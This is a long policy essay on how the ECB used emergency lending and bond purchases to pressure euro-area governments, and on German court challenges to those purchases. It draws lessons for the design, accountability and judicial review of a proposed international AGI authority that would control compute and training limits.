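The Meroni doctrine covers powers that one institution formally delegates to another. A body can also gain power over governments without delegation if it controls something they cannot do without. It can then make access depend on policies outside its mandate, and a government may have to accept them even if it has the legal right to refuse. The ECB was in this position during the euro crisis. Its mandate was price stability, but it pressed elected governments to cut spending, change employment law and apply for rescue loans.

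### Emergency lending to banks

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of deposits. It has put most of the money into long-term loans to homeowners and companies and keeps €5 billion in cash. If worried customers withdraw €1 billion a day, the cash runs out in five days, even if every borrower would eventually repay. A euro-area bank can normally borrow more from the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro countries' central banks) if it provides good collateral. Emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) is for solvent banks that have run out of such collateral. Their national central bank lends to them at its own risk and charges a penalty rate.

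Under the current rules, set out in the ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024), a national central bank must inform the ECB in advance if it plans to lend more than €500 million to one banking group. Above €2 billion, the ECB's Executive Board considers whether to involve the Governing Council, which has 24 hours to prohibit the loans, by a two-thirds majority, if it finds that they interfere with monetary policy. In an urgent case, the Council may instead agree to let the national central bank lend up to a ceiling for a short period.

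In its *Statement on New York Times articles* (2014), the ECB insists that it "neither provides nor approves" emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), which is legally correct. In a bank run, however, the ceiling on ELA limits how much money a whole country can take out of its banks. Once the banks reach it, they have to close or ration cash. A country with its own currency could create more money, but a euro country whose central bank is not allowed to lend would have to introduce another currency, and so probably leave the euro. Transparency International's 2017 study points out that no decision by the US Federal Reserve could eject a state from the United States.

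### Ireland, November 2010

Irish banks had financed a property boom, and in September 2008 the government guaranteed their debts for two years. Many of their bonds fell due as the guarantee ran out, and the banks could replace the money only by borrowing from central banks.

In a letter of 15 October 2010, reproduced in the Irish Times' *The Trichet-Lenihan letters*, ECB President Jean-Claude Trichet warned the Irish finance minister, Brian Lenihan, that the Governing Council could not commit to lending on this scale permanently. Its future decisions would depend on progress with budget cuts, bank restructuring and "structural reforms", a term that usually means changes to labour markets, pensions and competition. Trichet added that he trusted Ireland would aim for a deficit below 3% of GDP in 2014.

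On Friday 19 November he wrote again, in a letter marked secret. The Council would authorise further ELA only if the government committed itself in writing to four things:

1. It would ask the Eurogroup, the euro countries' finance ministers, for financial support.
2. The request would include a commitment to decisive budget cuts, structural reforms and bank restructuring, in agreement with the European Commission, the IMF and the ECB.
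3. Banks that needed capital would get it, partly from the rescue loans and partly from Ireland's own money, including its cash reserves.
4. The government would fully guarantee repayment of the ELA.

Trichet wanted a response before markets opened the following week. Lenihan replied on Sunday that the government had decided that day to seek external support. He wrote that the decision took account of the state of the markets and was "informed by your recent communications".

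Any lender might have asked for the guarantee and for properly capitalised banks. There was also a case for insisting on a rescue programme, because the Irish state had issued or guaranteed much of the banks' collateral, and these securities would lose value if the state could not pay its debts. Structural reforms have much less to do with whether a bank repays a loan.

In its *Irish letters*, a set of answers to its critics, the ECB attributes the crisis to Irish mistakes: an economy too reliant on construction, excessive lending and poor supervision of the banks. Unit labour costs had risen by 50% between 1998 and 2008, compared with 19% in the euro area. Ireland had also announced the 2008 guarantee, which tied the state's finances to those of the banks, without coordinating with its European partners. Markets then lost confidence, partly because European politicians were discussing losses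 for bondholders. Lenihan had complained about such comments on 4 November.

The ECB also says that its rules allow it to lend only to sound banks with adequate collateral, and that its support for Irish banks was already extraordinary. Eurosystem lending to Irish banks, including ELA, rose from about €90 billion in January 2010 to about €140 billion in November. The November total was around 85% of Irish GDP and a quarter of all the ECB's lending, although Ireland held less than 1% of the ECB's capital. In a November 2014 press release, the ECB denied that the letter "pushed Ireland into a programme" and attributed the application to the scale of the domestic crisis.

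The ECB is probably right that Ireland would soon have needed rescue loans. But its letter affected when Ireland applied and how freely it could bargain. With one weekend to answer and no other source of cash for its banks, the government could hardly hold out for better terms.

The ECB also opposed making the banks' senior bondholders, who rank ahead of many other creditors, share the losses. It argues that EU leaders had ruled this out until mid-2013. When the question returned in late 2011, imposing losses on Anglo Irish Bank's senior bondholders would have saved €3–4 billion. The ECB considered this too little to justify endangering a €24 billion recapitalisation of the Irish banks. Holders of riskier bonds had by then contributed almost €14 billion. The ECB's position may have been good financial judgement, but it was also a choice about whether investors or taxpayers should pay, and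 Majone's case for independent experts does not extend to redistribution.

Irish voters could not read the letter of 19 November for almost four years. Gavin Sheridan, a journalist, asked for it in December 2011 because he suspected that the ECB had pressured the government to accept a bailout, according to The Irish Times' *O'Reilly hits out at ECB for lack of transparency on Irish bailout*. The ECB repeatedly refused, saying it had to protect Ireland's financial stability. Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, inspected the letter and was not convinced by this reason.

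Mario Draghi, who had succeeded Trichet as ECB President in 2011, told O'Reilly in March 2014 that the letter had to remain confidential for the time being. On 6 November he agreed to release it. *Follow-up to European Ombudsman's proposal for a friendly solution* (Draghi, 2014) explains that he did so because the ECB had finished a review of the Irish banks' health and Ireland could borrow on good terms again. O'Reilly said the release should "clearly" have happened much earlier (EU Reporter, *Ombudsman welcomes ECB decision to release 'Irish ECB letter'*, 2014).

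Secrecy was justified in November 2010 because depositors who learned that the ECB might stop lending would have rushed to withdraw their savings. It is hard to see how that reason could have lasted until 2014. Lenihan's reply was already public by then, but it referred to Trichet's conditions only by number. Irish voters had removed the government in February 2011, Lenihan had died that June, and Trichet had left office in October, so publication came too late for anyone to question either man while he was in office.

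### Italy, August 2011

Italy's banks did not depend on ELA in the same way, but its government needed to borrow, and investors were demanding higher interest rates. The ECB could bring those rates down by buying Italian government bonds.

On 5 August 2011, ECB President Jean-Claude Trichet and Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, wrote to Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi about a wide range of domestic policy. They wanted large-scale privatisation of local public services, pay bargaining at the level of individual firms and a review of the rules on hiring and dismissal. They also wanted Italy to balance its budget in 2013, a year earlier than planned, mainly by cutting spending. They called for tighter pension rules and said the government should consider reducing public employees' pay. They also suggested a constitutional amendment on fiscal rules, and abolishing or merging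 layers of administration such as the provinces.

They even specified that the Italian government should act by decree-law and that parliament should ratify the measures by the end of September. An Italian decree-law takes effect at once and lapses unless parliament approves it within sixty days, so members of parliament would have been voting on measures already in force, while investors watched for any sign that they might reject them.

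In their letter, Trichet and Draghi did not mention bond purchases or threaten to withhold anything. But two days later, on 7 August 2011, the Governing Council welcomed new reform announcements by Italy and Spain, whose government had received a similar letter. In the same statement, the ECB announced that it would actively use its bond-buying programme "on the basis of the above assessments". The BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* reports that the ECB, still under Trichet, had always rejected suggestions that the purchases were linked to demands for austerity.

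The ECB may have made no bargain and simply thought that buying bonds would be useless, or would finance reckless borrowing, unless the government changed course. Even so, Berlusconi had good reason to think that the purchases depended on his answer. Transparency International treats the letters to Ireland, Spain and Italy alike, as cases in which the ECB made its support conditional on specific reforms. But the evidence for Italy is more circumstantial than for Ireland, where Trichet put the condition in writing.

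The pressure did not always work. By the end of September the Italian parliament had passed a €60 billion austerity package, but the government had implemented the pay and pension reforms only partially or not at all. Italians learned of the demands within eight weeks only because somebody leaked the letter and the newspaper Corriere della Sera published it. Opposition parties said the letter proved that Berlusconi had put Italy under the ECB's "trusteeship".

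Berlusconi resigned in November, and Mario Monti formed a government of technocrats. Transparency International mentions reports that the ECB had suspended its purchases of Italian bonds because Italy was not complying, and argues that the resulting jump in borrowing costs helped bring Berlusconi down. This is hard to prove, because investors had other reasons to sell the bonds and Berlusconi was losing his majority in parliament.

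### Cyprus, March 2013

The ECB gave Cyprus its ultimatum in public. On Thursday 21 March, it announced in its *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2013) that emergency lending to Cypriot banks would continue at its current level only until Monday. After that, the Council would consider it only if Cyprus had an EU/IMF programme that would make the banks concerned solvent. Parliament had rejected a rescue plan two days earlier because it included a levy on deposits. According to European Sources Online's *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2013), talks about Russian aid had failed, and members of parliament were about to vote on other ways of raising the money. The government reached a deal with its lenders early on Monday.

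This condition was much closer to the ECB's mandate than the demands on Italy were, because central banks are not allowed to give emergency liquidity assistance to insolvent banks. Publishing it was also fairly safe, since the Cypriot banks had been shut for days, so depositors could not start a run.

It was difficult to decide when a bank had become insolvent. The ECB later explained that it did not supervise the banks at the time and had relied on the Central Bank of Cyprus, which confirmed that the bank in question was solvent. The European Parliament complained that the ECB switched between two definitions of solvency. One was based on whether a bank met the minimum capital requirements on a given day, and the other on how it would do in future scenarios. Because a bank could be insolvent under the first definition but solvent under the second, the ECB had considerable freedom to choose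 when to end support.

The 2024 agreement narrows that freedom. A bank counts as solvent if it meets four minimum capital ratios, including core capital of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or has a credible prospect of meeting them again within 24 weeks. The Council can still extend this period in exceptional cases. Once a bank has received ELA for more than twelve months, the Council may also impose "additional requirements and conditions", which the agreement does not define.

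### Greece, summer 2015

Greek banks held many of their own government's bonds, whose credit ratings were too low for them to serve as collateral for ordinary Eurosystem loans. The ECB had waived its minimum rating for these bonds in 2010, when Greece agreed to its first rescue programme, and had withdrawn and restored the waiver twice in 2012. On 4 February 2015, ten days after the left-wing party Syriza won an election by promising to renegotiate the programme, the ECB withdrew the waiver again. It argued that it could no longer expect Greece to complete its programme review successfully. From then on the banks relied heavily on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA).

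According to Transparency International, the Governing Council was reportedly almost evenly divided over ending the waiver early. The governors of the Greek, Cypriot, Irish and French central banks had no vote at that meeting because of the rotation system, which may have affected the outcome. The waiver would have expired at the end of February anyway, so some observers saw the decision as a warning to Athens and the other governments to reach an agreement quickly.

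For months savers moved money out of Greek banks, and the Council kept raising the ELA ceiling without announcing it. In late June the government rejected its lenders' latest offer and called a referendum on it for 5 July. On 28 June the ECB froze the ceiling at its 26 June level (ECB, *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level*, 2015). The government closed the banks the same day and introduced capital controls, which restricted transfers abroad and, at the time of the vote, limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day.

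About 61% of voters rejected the offer. The next day the Council left the ceiling unchanged and adjusted the "haircuts" on the banks' collateral, according to the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015). A haircut is the part of an asset's value that a lender disregards. With a 40% haircut, a €100 bond supports a €60 loan, and raising the haircut to 50% reduces the loan to €50. Greece agreed to a third programme with its lenders a week after the vote, the ECB raised the ceiling on 16 July, and the banks reopened on 20 July.

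The ECB could reply that it had left the existing loans in place, and that a government about to lose its rescue programme might default on the bonds that supported the banks. Lending more would then have meant lending to insolvent banks. Transparency International acknowledges that the ECB faced a dilemma. To keep raising the ceiling on its lending, it would have had to maintain that the Greek banks were solvent, but freezing the ceiling for a few days beyond 16 July would probably have forced Greece out of the euro. The refusal to offer Greece easier terms also came mainly from other euro-area governments, which answered to their own voters.

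But the ECB also took part in those negotiations. It belonged to the "Troika" with the Commission and the IMF, which negotiated the terms of rescue programmes and checked whether countries kept to them. Draghi told the European Parliament in 2013 that the ECB only advised and the Eurogroup decided. However, Greek ministers could not treat the ECB as an ordinary adviser, because it could also freeze their banks' funding. The Parliament found that the ECB's role in the Troika conflicted with its mandate and recommended that the ECB become a silent observer.

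### The unpublished legal opinion

Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's finance minister until July 2015, and Fabio De Masi, then a German member of the European Parliament, asked the ECB to release a legal opinion it had received on Article 14.4 of its Statute, which allows the Governing Council to object to emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). An outside adviser had written the opinion in April 2015, according to Agence Europe's *Court dismisses appeal by Mr De Masi and Mr Varoufakis*. More than 18,000 people supported the request, as De Masi notes in *Fabio De Masi and Yanis Varoufakis sue the ECB*, but the ECB refused it in 2017.

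The two men sued and lost. Canepa and Siebelt (2019) report in *EU court shields ECB from disclosing key document in Greek crisis* that the General Court allowed the ECB to protect its "space to think", both in 2015 and afterwards. An ECB spokesman had said that the opinion came at least two months before the freeze and that the bank wanted to protect its advisers and internal deliberations.

On appeal, an Advocate General thought the lower court had made a mistake, according to DiEM25, the political movement Varoufakis helped to found. But the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in December 2020. Varoufakis and De Masi argued that the ECB should have had to show that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, as the treaties' principle of transparency seemed to require. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-342/19 P / Judgment* (2020) shows that the judges did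 not rule on whether the ECB's access rules conflict with that principle, because the applicants had not raised the point in the lower court.

The ECB had used a power that could decide whether a country kept its currency, and outsiders could not find out whether its own adviser had thought the power extended that far. However, advisers may well write more frankly if they expect confidentiality, and their opinions have no legal force. A court could interpret Article 14.4 for itself if someone brought an admissible case.

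### How accountable the ECB became

Transparency International concluded in 2017 that the ECB had saved the euro area's financial system but had overreached in a way incompatible with democratic principles. It partly blamed elected politicians, who had often been content to let the ECB do their "dirty work". It recommended that the ECB give up any substantive role in the Troika, and that any conditions the ECB set in future for helping a government be published and co-signed by the President of the Eurogroup and the European Parliament.

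Some political scientists argue that the ECB came out of the crisis more accountable. Its president, Mario Draghi, defended its policies before the German parliament in 2012, although he had no duty to appear there. In 2013 the ECB published its rules on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), which dated from 1999, and it later began to publish accounts of its monetary policy meetings. They see these changes as a deliberate strategy, because a central bank that explains itself can better defend its independence.

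The two assessments are compatible because they concern different parts of Bovens's definition of accountability. The ECB explains itself much more than it used to, but others have gained little power to impose consequences on it. It told the European Parliament that it was not accountable to national parliaments, and it ignored a request to evaluate the effects of its advice in the Troika. Even the new openness about ELA has limits. Under the 2024 agreement, a national central bank may announce the ceiling, but the announcement should not refer to the Governing Council's assessments or decisions, and the Council may object to the wording.

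Joint signatures might not have helped Ireland much. The Eurogroup's President spoke for the countries that would lend the money, and several of them also wanted Ireland to apply, so his signature could have increased the pressure. Publishing the letter would have done more for Irish voters, if it came late enough to avoid a bank run, probably after a few months.

### The conditions for bond purchases since 2022

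The ECB now has published criteria for helping a country whose borrowing costs rise for reasons that its economy does not justify. Under the ECB's *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (2022), it can buy that country's bonds without a limit set in advance. The instrument belongs to the same family as earlier purchases that opponents challenged in the German courts. The Governing Council considers four criteria:

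1. The country complies with EU budget rules. A country already under the procedure for excessive deficits can still qualify if the Council of the EU has not found that it failed to act on its recommendations.
2. It has no severe economic imbalances, judged in a similar way under a separate EU procedure.
3. Its public debt is sustainable. The ECB takes account of analyses by the Commission, the IMF and others as well as its own.
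4. Its economic policies are sound, which includes keeping the commitments it made in return for EU recovery funds and following the Commission's budget recommendations.

This is much better than the letter to Berlusconi. Governments know the criteria in advance, and other institutions do much of the judging. The ECB could no longer cite a private list of its own if it wanted Italy to raise its retirement age. However, the criteria are only "an input" into the decision, and the ECB can adjust them as circumstances change. BNP Paribas quotes the ECB as saying that the Governing Council will decide on eligibility "in sovereignty". A country could therefore be refused help even if it met all four criteria, or perhaps receive help even if it missed one.

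The Jacques Delors Centre's *Transmission Protection Instrument* argues that the criteria also give the Commission and the Council of the EU more power to make governments obey the budget rules. A government that broke these rules used to risk mainly a modest fine, but it could now also lose the ECB's support in a panic. Ministers in the Council do at least answer to national parliaments.

### Access to AI as leverage

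An AGI authority could acquire similar influence if it controlled computing power or the best models. Under the Intelsat plan, countries outside the project keep its benefits only while they are in "good standing". Forethought would count unauthorised training runs as a breach, along with cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members.

The conditions are short and mostly concern the dangers that the project is meant to prevent. Without some penalty, a country could build a dangerous system and still enjoy the profits, and exclusion from trade is a milder way to stop it than force. But the draft treaty does not define aggressive action. A country's hospitals and tax offices might run on the project's models while its parliament considers a heavy tax on foreign AI services. If a board member remarked that some governments regard the tax as aggressive and may want to review the country's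 standing, parliament might drop the tax even though no vote had taken place. Trichet's letter of 15 October 2010 put similar pressure on Ireland by warning it about future lending without refusing any.

Decisions about good standing need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any of them. The draft does not specify what happens when a vote fails. If countries kept their standing until two-thirds voted to remove it, the United States could protect a friendly government that broke the rules. If countries needed a two-thirds vote to gain standing, the United States could shut out any country by itself.

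A country that lost its standing would lose trade, access to the models, and the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. The ECB could threaten a country's banks, but it had no army. The members' promise should not depend on a vote about standing, and the treaty could make it unconditional.

The pressure on a country would depend on how quickly it needed the resource. Greek banks needed cash within days. A government with its own data centres and copies of older models could manage for longer, so the countries with the least technology would be the easiest to pressure.

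Requiring that conditions relate to the authority's mandate would not restrain it much. Trichet could connect Ireland's budget to the ECB's mandate because the budget affected the value of government bonds, which banks used as collateral when they borrowed. An AGI authority could argue just as easily that a country's energy policy, universities or press laws affected its ability to enforce a training limit. A closed list of conditions in the treaty, with measurable tests like the capital ratios for ELA, would restrain it more. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes closer to such a list, because access to chips would depend only on whether a country regulated AI properly, though someone would still have to define proper regulation.

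The authority could also separate the people who verify compliance from those who negotiate with governments, which the ECB did not do in the Troika. Inspectors would report whether a country had exceeded the training limit and take no part in talks about trade or money. Any official who warned a government that it might lose access would have to do so in writing and publish the warning within a few months. Without this rule, a right to appeal formal decisions would not cover most of the pressure on governments.

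The authority could cut off some kinds of access and not others. If inspectors suspected a forbidden training run, it could stop deliveries of new chips at once, because waiting might let the country finish the run. It could leave hospitals' access to existing models in place until an independent panel had examined the evidence. The government would then have time to contest the accusation without its public services failing.

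## German Constitutional Court challenges to ECB bond purchases

The most persistent legal challenges to the ECB's bond purchases came from Germany, which did not need the ECB's emergency help. Thousands of Germans complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the ECB was exceeding its powers, and in 2020 some of them won. The judges ordered Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to stop buying bonds within three months unless the ECB showed that the purchases did not have disproportionate side effects.

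### The right to vote as a ground for suing

Article 38 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, gives citizens the right to elect the federal parliament, the Bundestag. That right would mean little if the Bundestag no longer decided anything important, so the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) reads it as a right to be subject only to public authority that citizens "can legitimate and influence".

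The Bundestag may transfer powers to the EU, as it did when it approved the EU treaties, but it may not let the EU decide for itself what further powers to have. If an EU body takes a power that no treaty gives it, no one elected by Germans has agreed to this, and a vote for the Bundestag counts for less. The German government and the Bundestag therefore have a duty to voters to watch for such cases and act against them. A voter can sue them in the Constitutional Court for failing to do so, but cannot sue the ECB there.

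The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016) calls what voters lose through European integration a "drop in influence". The judges accept this loss if it goes no further than the transfer of powers justifies. A German therefore has no case on the grounds that the ECB's mandate is wrong or that interest rates are too low.

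Ultra vires review is a court's check on whether a body has acted outside the powers conferred on it. The German Constitutional Court has made such challenges hard to win. The body must have manifestly exceeded its powers and caused a structurally significant shift of power away from the member states, for example by doing something that would normally require a treaty amendment. The German judges must also accept the interpretation of the EU's Court of Justice, even if there are weighty arguments against it, unless it is objectively arbitrary. In 2019 they applied these tests to the EU's banking union and found no such breach.

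The bond cases also depended on proportionality, which German judges examine in three steps. If a central bank buys bonds to raise inflation, they ask whether the purchases can achieve that, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the harm, for instance to savers, is out of proportion to the benefit. Courts often use this test to protect individuals from the state. Large bond purchases affect both monetary policy, which belongs to the ECB, and economic policy, which mostly belongs to national governments, and in the bond cases the test helped mark the boundary between them.

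### The OMT programme

In the summer of 2012, Mario Draghi promised that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to restore confidence in the euro. In September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-62/14, Gauweiler*, OMT would have allowed the ECB to buy unlimited amounts of bonds from selected euro countries close to bankruptcy, provided they took part in an adjustment programme.

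More than 11,000 people complained to the German court. As *The legality of outright monetary transactions (OMT)* explains, the judges admitted the complaints although the ECB had not yet bought any bonds under OMT. They seriously doubted that OMT was lawful, because they saw it as economic policy. On 14 January 2014 they asked the Court of Justice for a ruling, the first time the German court had done so, according to an Advocate General's opinion (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015).

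The Court of Justice upheld OMT in June 2015, in a case named after Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician who was one of the complainants. It reasoned that the ECB needs "broad discretion" because it has to make technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments (European Court of Justice, 2015). A year later the German judges accepted the ruling, but with "serious objections". They thought the Court of Justice had taken the ECB's word for what the programme was meant to do. They also argued that courts should review the ECB's mandate especially strictly because its independence weakens the democratic basis of its actions.

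The EU judges deferred to the ECB because its officials know more about monetary policy than judges do. The German judges wanted closer scrutiny because voters cannot remove those officials. Both arguments have merit. Expertise is a good reason to let the ECB choose between measures within its powers, but a poor reason to let it decide how far those powers extend. However, judges need some economics to tell whether a bond purchase is monetary policy, and therefore whether the ECB has the power to make it.

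The German judges allowed the Bundesbank to take part in OMT only under conditions drawn from the *Gauweiler* judgment:

- The ECB does not announce purchases in advance.
- It limits their volume from the outset.
- It waits for a minimum period after a government issues bonds before buying them.
- It buys only the bonds of countries that can still borrow on the market.
- It keeps bonds until they mature only in exceptional cases.
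- It stops buying, and resells what it has bought, once the intervention is no longer necessary.

The limit on volume fits awkwardly with a programme that had reassured investors largely because it had no limit.

### The PSPP and the judgment of May 2020

The ECB launched the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP) in March 2015 because inflation across the euro area was too low. The Eurosystem's central banks bought government bonds from investors, which pushed up bond prices and lowered interest rates. A bond that pays €3 a year earns a buyer 3% at a price of €100, but only 2.5% at €120. Cheaper borrowing was supposed to encourage spending and bring inflation closer to 2%. By November 2019 the purchases had reached almost €2.1 trillion.

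More than 1,700 people joined one of the four sets of complaints, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020). The German judges again asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for a ruling, and in December 2018 it replied in *Weiss* that the programme was within the ECB's mandate and proportionate. It looked only for manifest errors and found none, reasoning that inflation was far below the ECB's target, that milder measures would not have worked as well, and that the programme was temporary and limited. On possible harm, it discussed little except the losses that central banks might make on the bonds.

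The ECB chose not to attend the German court's hearing in July 2019. On 5 May 2020 the judges ruled by seven to one that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the economic side effects of its bond-purchase programme. The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) lists many of these effects. Governments could borrow more cheaply, savers lost income, and companies that were no longer viable stayed in business. Banks transferred risky bonds to the central banks. The longer the programme lasted, the harder it would become for the ECB to end it without endangering the monetary union.

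The judges said they could not tell whether these effects outweighed the benefits, because the ECB had not compared them in its decisions. The ECB might therefore bring the same policy within its powers by explaining it properly. If the ECB only has the power to make proportionate purchases, a court needs to see its reasoning to know whether it has stayed within that power, even though good reasons cannot normally give a body a power it lacks. The judges also rejected the complaint that the ECB was illegally financing governments, partly because it could buy no more than 33% of any bond issue.

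The German judges went much further in their criticism of *Weiss*. They said the Court of Justice had accepted the ECB's stated aim without question and ignored the programme's actual effects, which left the ECB free to extend its powers. They found this part of the judgment "simply not comprehensible" and held that it did not bind Germany. According to EU Law Live's *PSPP*, the German court had never before declared a judgment of the Court of Justice ultra vires.

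The ruling is weakest where it calls the Court of Justice's review arbitrary. The Federal Constitutional Court acknowledges that the Court of Justice generally does not weigh harms against benefits as German judges do, and that its light review "may well be in line with" its case law in other fields. That method may be too lenient for an independent central bank, but it is hard to call a court's usual method arbitrary. The German judges argued that the Court of Justice does consider actual effects in other areas, for instance when a rule that looks neutral discriminates in practice.

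### How the ECB's reasons reached the Bundestag

The judges had no authority over the ECB, so they directed their order at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. It would have to stop buying bonds under the PSPP within three months, and plan to sell those it held, unless the ECB adopted a new decision with a proper assessment. The court also required the German government and the Bundestag to press the ECB to make that assessment.

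This was awkward for the ECB, which answers to the EU's courts, not national ones. Replying directly to the German judges might have encouraged courts in other countries to make their own demands, but if the ECB had ignored the judges, it might have lost the participation of the Bundesbank, the largest national central bank in the programme.

The ECB's Governing Council got round this by discussing the costs and benefits of its bond purchases at its meeting of 3–4 June and publishing an account of the discussion on 25 June. It also let the Bundesbank give confidential documents to the German government, which could share them with the Bundestag if they were kept secure.

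The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) shows that the remaining steps took less than a week. The finance ministry received the documents on Friday 26 June and forwarded them to the Bundestag's president the same day, with a letter saying that the ECB's assessment was satisfactory. Members could read them over the weekend in the parliament's Secret Records Office, and from Monday the ECB's secrecy requirements no longer applied to several of the documents. On Thursday 2 July a broad majority declared that the ECB had met the court's requirements. The right-wing AfD voted against and the Left party abstained. A few members from parties that supported the resolution complained that the documents were in English, partly secret and not good enough.

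The complainants also asked to see the documents. When the Bundestag and the finance ministry failed to provide them, the complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment, but the judges refused in April 2021. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) gives the procedural reason that an enforcement order cannot cover steps taken after the original judgment. The judges added that the application would have failed anyway, because the government and the Bundestag had wide discretion over how to respond and would have breached their duty only by doing nothing or something plainly inadequate. The judges did not decide whether the ECB's assessment was good enough in every respect.

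The European Commission still objected to the German court's treatment of *Weiss*. In June 2021 it opened an infringement procedure, which could have led to fines (Euronews, *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling*, 2021; Brussels Report, *Primacy of EU law is being undermined*, 2021). It closed the case on 2 December. Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB ‘quantitative easing’, Commission closes infringement procedure* reports that Germany had given "very strong" commitments to the primacy of EU law over conflicting national law. The government also promised to use all the means it had to avoid another ultra vires finding, though these are limited because it cannot tell the Constitutional Court how to rule.

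### The dispute over the judgment

Fabbrini, a professor of EU law, argues that the primacy of EU law is necessary to keep the member states equal. If German judges may set aside a ruling of the Court of Justice, judges in Portugal and Malta may do the same, but the ECB would have less reason to listen to them, because it could continue a bond programme much more easily without Malta's central bank than without the Bundesbank. A contributor to Just Money thought the judgment "cloaks German hegemony in the mantle of democracy". People in other countries whom the purchases helped, such as a Spanish worker who might otherwise have lost a job, had no vote in Germany and so no right to bring a complaint there.

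The Commission called the German ruling "a dangerous precedent" for courts elsewhere. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that parts of the EU treaties were incompatible with the Polish constitution. Poland's government had welcomed the German ruling, but it had already been in dispute with the EU for several years over the independence of Polish judges, so the ruling probably gave it a useful argument rather than a motive.

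Höpner (2020), a German political scientist, defends the ruling, arguing that a hierarchy of courts makes sense only within the EU's powers and cannot settle a dispute over where those powers end. If the Court of Justice always has the last word, one EU institution decides how much power the others have. The German judges acknowledged that EU law would lose its uniformity if every country could readily use its own courts to reject EU acts, but they wrote that without any national review the EU could in effect amend its own treaties.

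Defenders also say that the judges obtained an explanation that nobody else had obtained. The evidence is mixed. The finance ministry maintained that the Governing Council had regularly assessed the programme from the start, and in January 2020 the ECB had already announced a review of its policies' side effects. But members of the Bundestag had not seen the confidential documents before the judgment, and the ECB discussed proportionality in far more detail afterwards. Its 2021 strategy commits it to considering the proportionality and possible side effects of its decisions.

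The judgment did not change the ECB's purchases, which continued at the planned pace of €20 billion a month plus a temporary €120 billion for 2020. *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)*, a statement by Bündnis Bürgerwille, an association that supported the complaints, had predicted that the ECB would struggle to find a convincing justification, but the Bundestag accepted one within a week of receiving the documents.

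### A duty to give reasons for a training limit

A treaty could place a similar duty on an AGI authority. Whenever the authority changed the limit on training runs, it would have to explain what danger the change would reduce, which milder measures it had rejected and what harm it expected the change to cause.

Judges could enforce this duty without being experts on AI, because they would ask whether the authority had considered the main side effects and whether an informed reader could follow its reasoning, not whether they would have set the same limit. An obvious weakness is that a well-staffed authority could learn to write plausible reasons for almost anything. But written reasons would at least give critics something to check. If the authority predicted that a lower limit would barely affect drug research, and laboratories then had to abandon dozens of projects, the authority would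 find it harder to make the same prediction again.

The treaty would also have to specify what happens when the authority's reasons for a decision are inadequate. The German judges gave the ECB three months to justify its bond purchases, after which the Bundesbank would have had to stop buying. If a training limit lapsed in the same way, a developer might finish a dangerous model before the authority had rewritten its explanation. It would be safer to keep a new limit in force while the authority corrected its reasons if the limit was stricter than the old one, and to suspend it if it was looser. To stop the authority from delaying, the treaty could require the member states to vote on the stricter limit if no adequate explanation arrived within, say, sixty days.

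Someone also needs the right to demand the reasons for a decision. Any German voter can do this if the alleged breach is serious enough, but courts in most countries offer no comparable right. An AGI treaty could give this right to national parliaments and to companies directly affected by a decision. Parliaments could receive secret evidence, as the Bundestag did, preferably in a language their members understand and with more than five days to read it.

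### The choice of a reviewing court

Suppose an AGI authority lowers its training limit, and a company with a half-finished training run says the authority has exceeded its powers. The treaty could leave the dispute to the company's national courts, create a tribunal, or provide for no court.

A treaty could leave out a court, as ISIA's draft does. This avoids waiting for judgments and conflicts between them, but national courts could still become involved. Immunity from suit, which international organisations usually have, would not have stopped the German complainants, because they sued their own government and parliament. A company could similarly ask its national courts to stop its government from enforcing the limit, which might lead to national review that the drafters had not planned for.

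National courts are the slowest option if they work as they did in Germany. The Constitutional Court took almost four years from the announcement of OMT to rule finally that it was acceptable, and more than five years from the start of the PSPP to find fault with it. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, training would become about 240 times more efficient in five years, so a judgment on the original limit would be of little use by then.

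National judges can act faster by suspending a measure while they consider it, but this delays everyone else. In 2021 a complaint led by Bernd Lucke, a former Eurosceptic member of the European Parliament, held up Germany's ratification of the financing for the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The judges lifted the suspension after about four weeks (Agence Europe, *German Constitutional Court lifts suspension of Berlin’s ratification of ‘Own Resources Decision’*), which is longer than some AI training runs take.

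Conflicting rulings would do more damage to a training limit than to a bond programme. If the Bundesbank had withdrawn, the other central banks could have gone on buying their own countries' bonds. But if a court in one country with large data centres set the limit aside, developers there could build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build. If a treaty had 100 members and the courts of each had an independent 1% chance of rejecting the limit, the chance that at least one would reject it would be about 63%. Most members would have no data centres large enough for this to matter, but the few that did would also have companies with the money and motive to sue.

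A government could also use its own courts to escape the limit. The German government had no such plan; it lost the case, then quickly accepted the ECB's explanation and assured the Commission that it respected EU law. In China, where courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, a court would probably rule against the limit only if the government wanted it to. The government could then claim that it had to obey the court. Under international law, domestic law is no excuse for breaking a treaty, but other members would still have to decide whether to retaliate.

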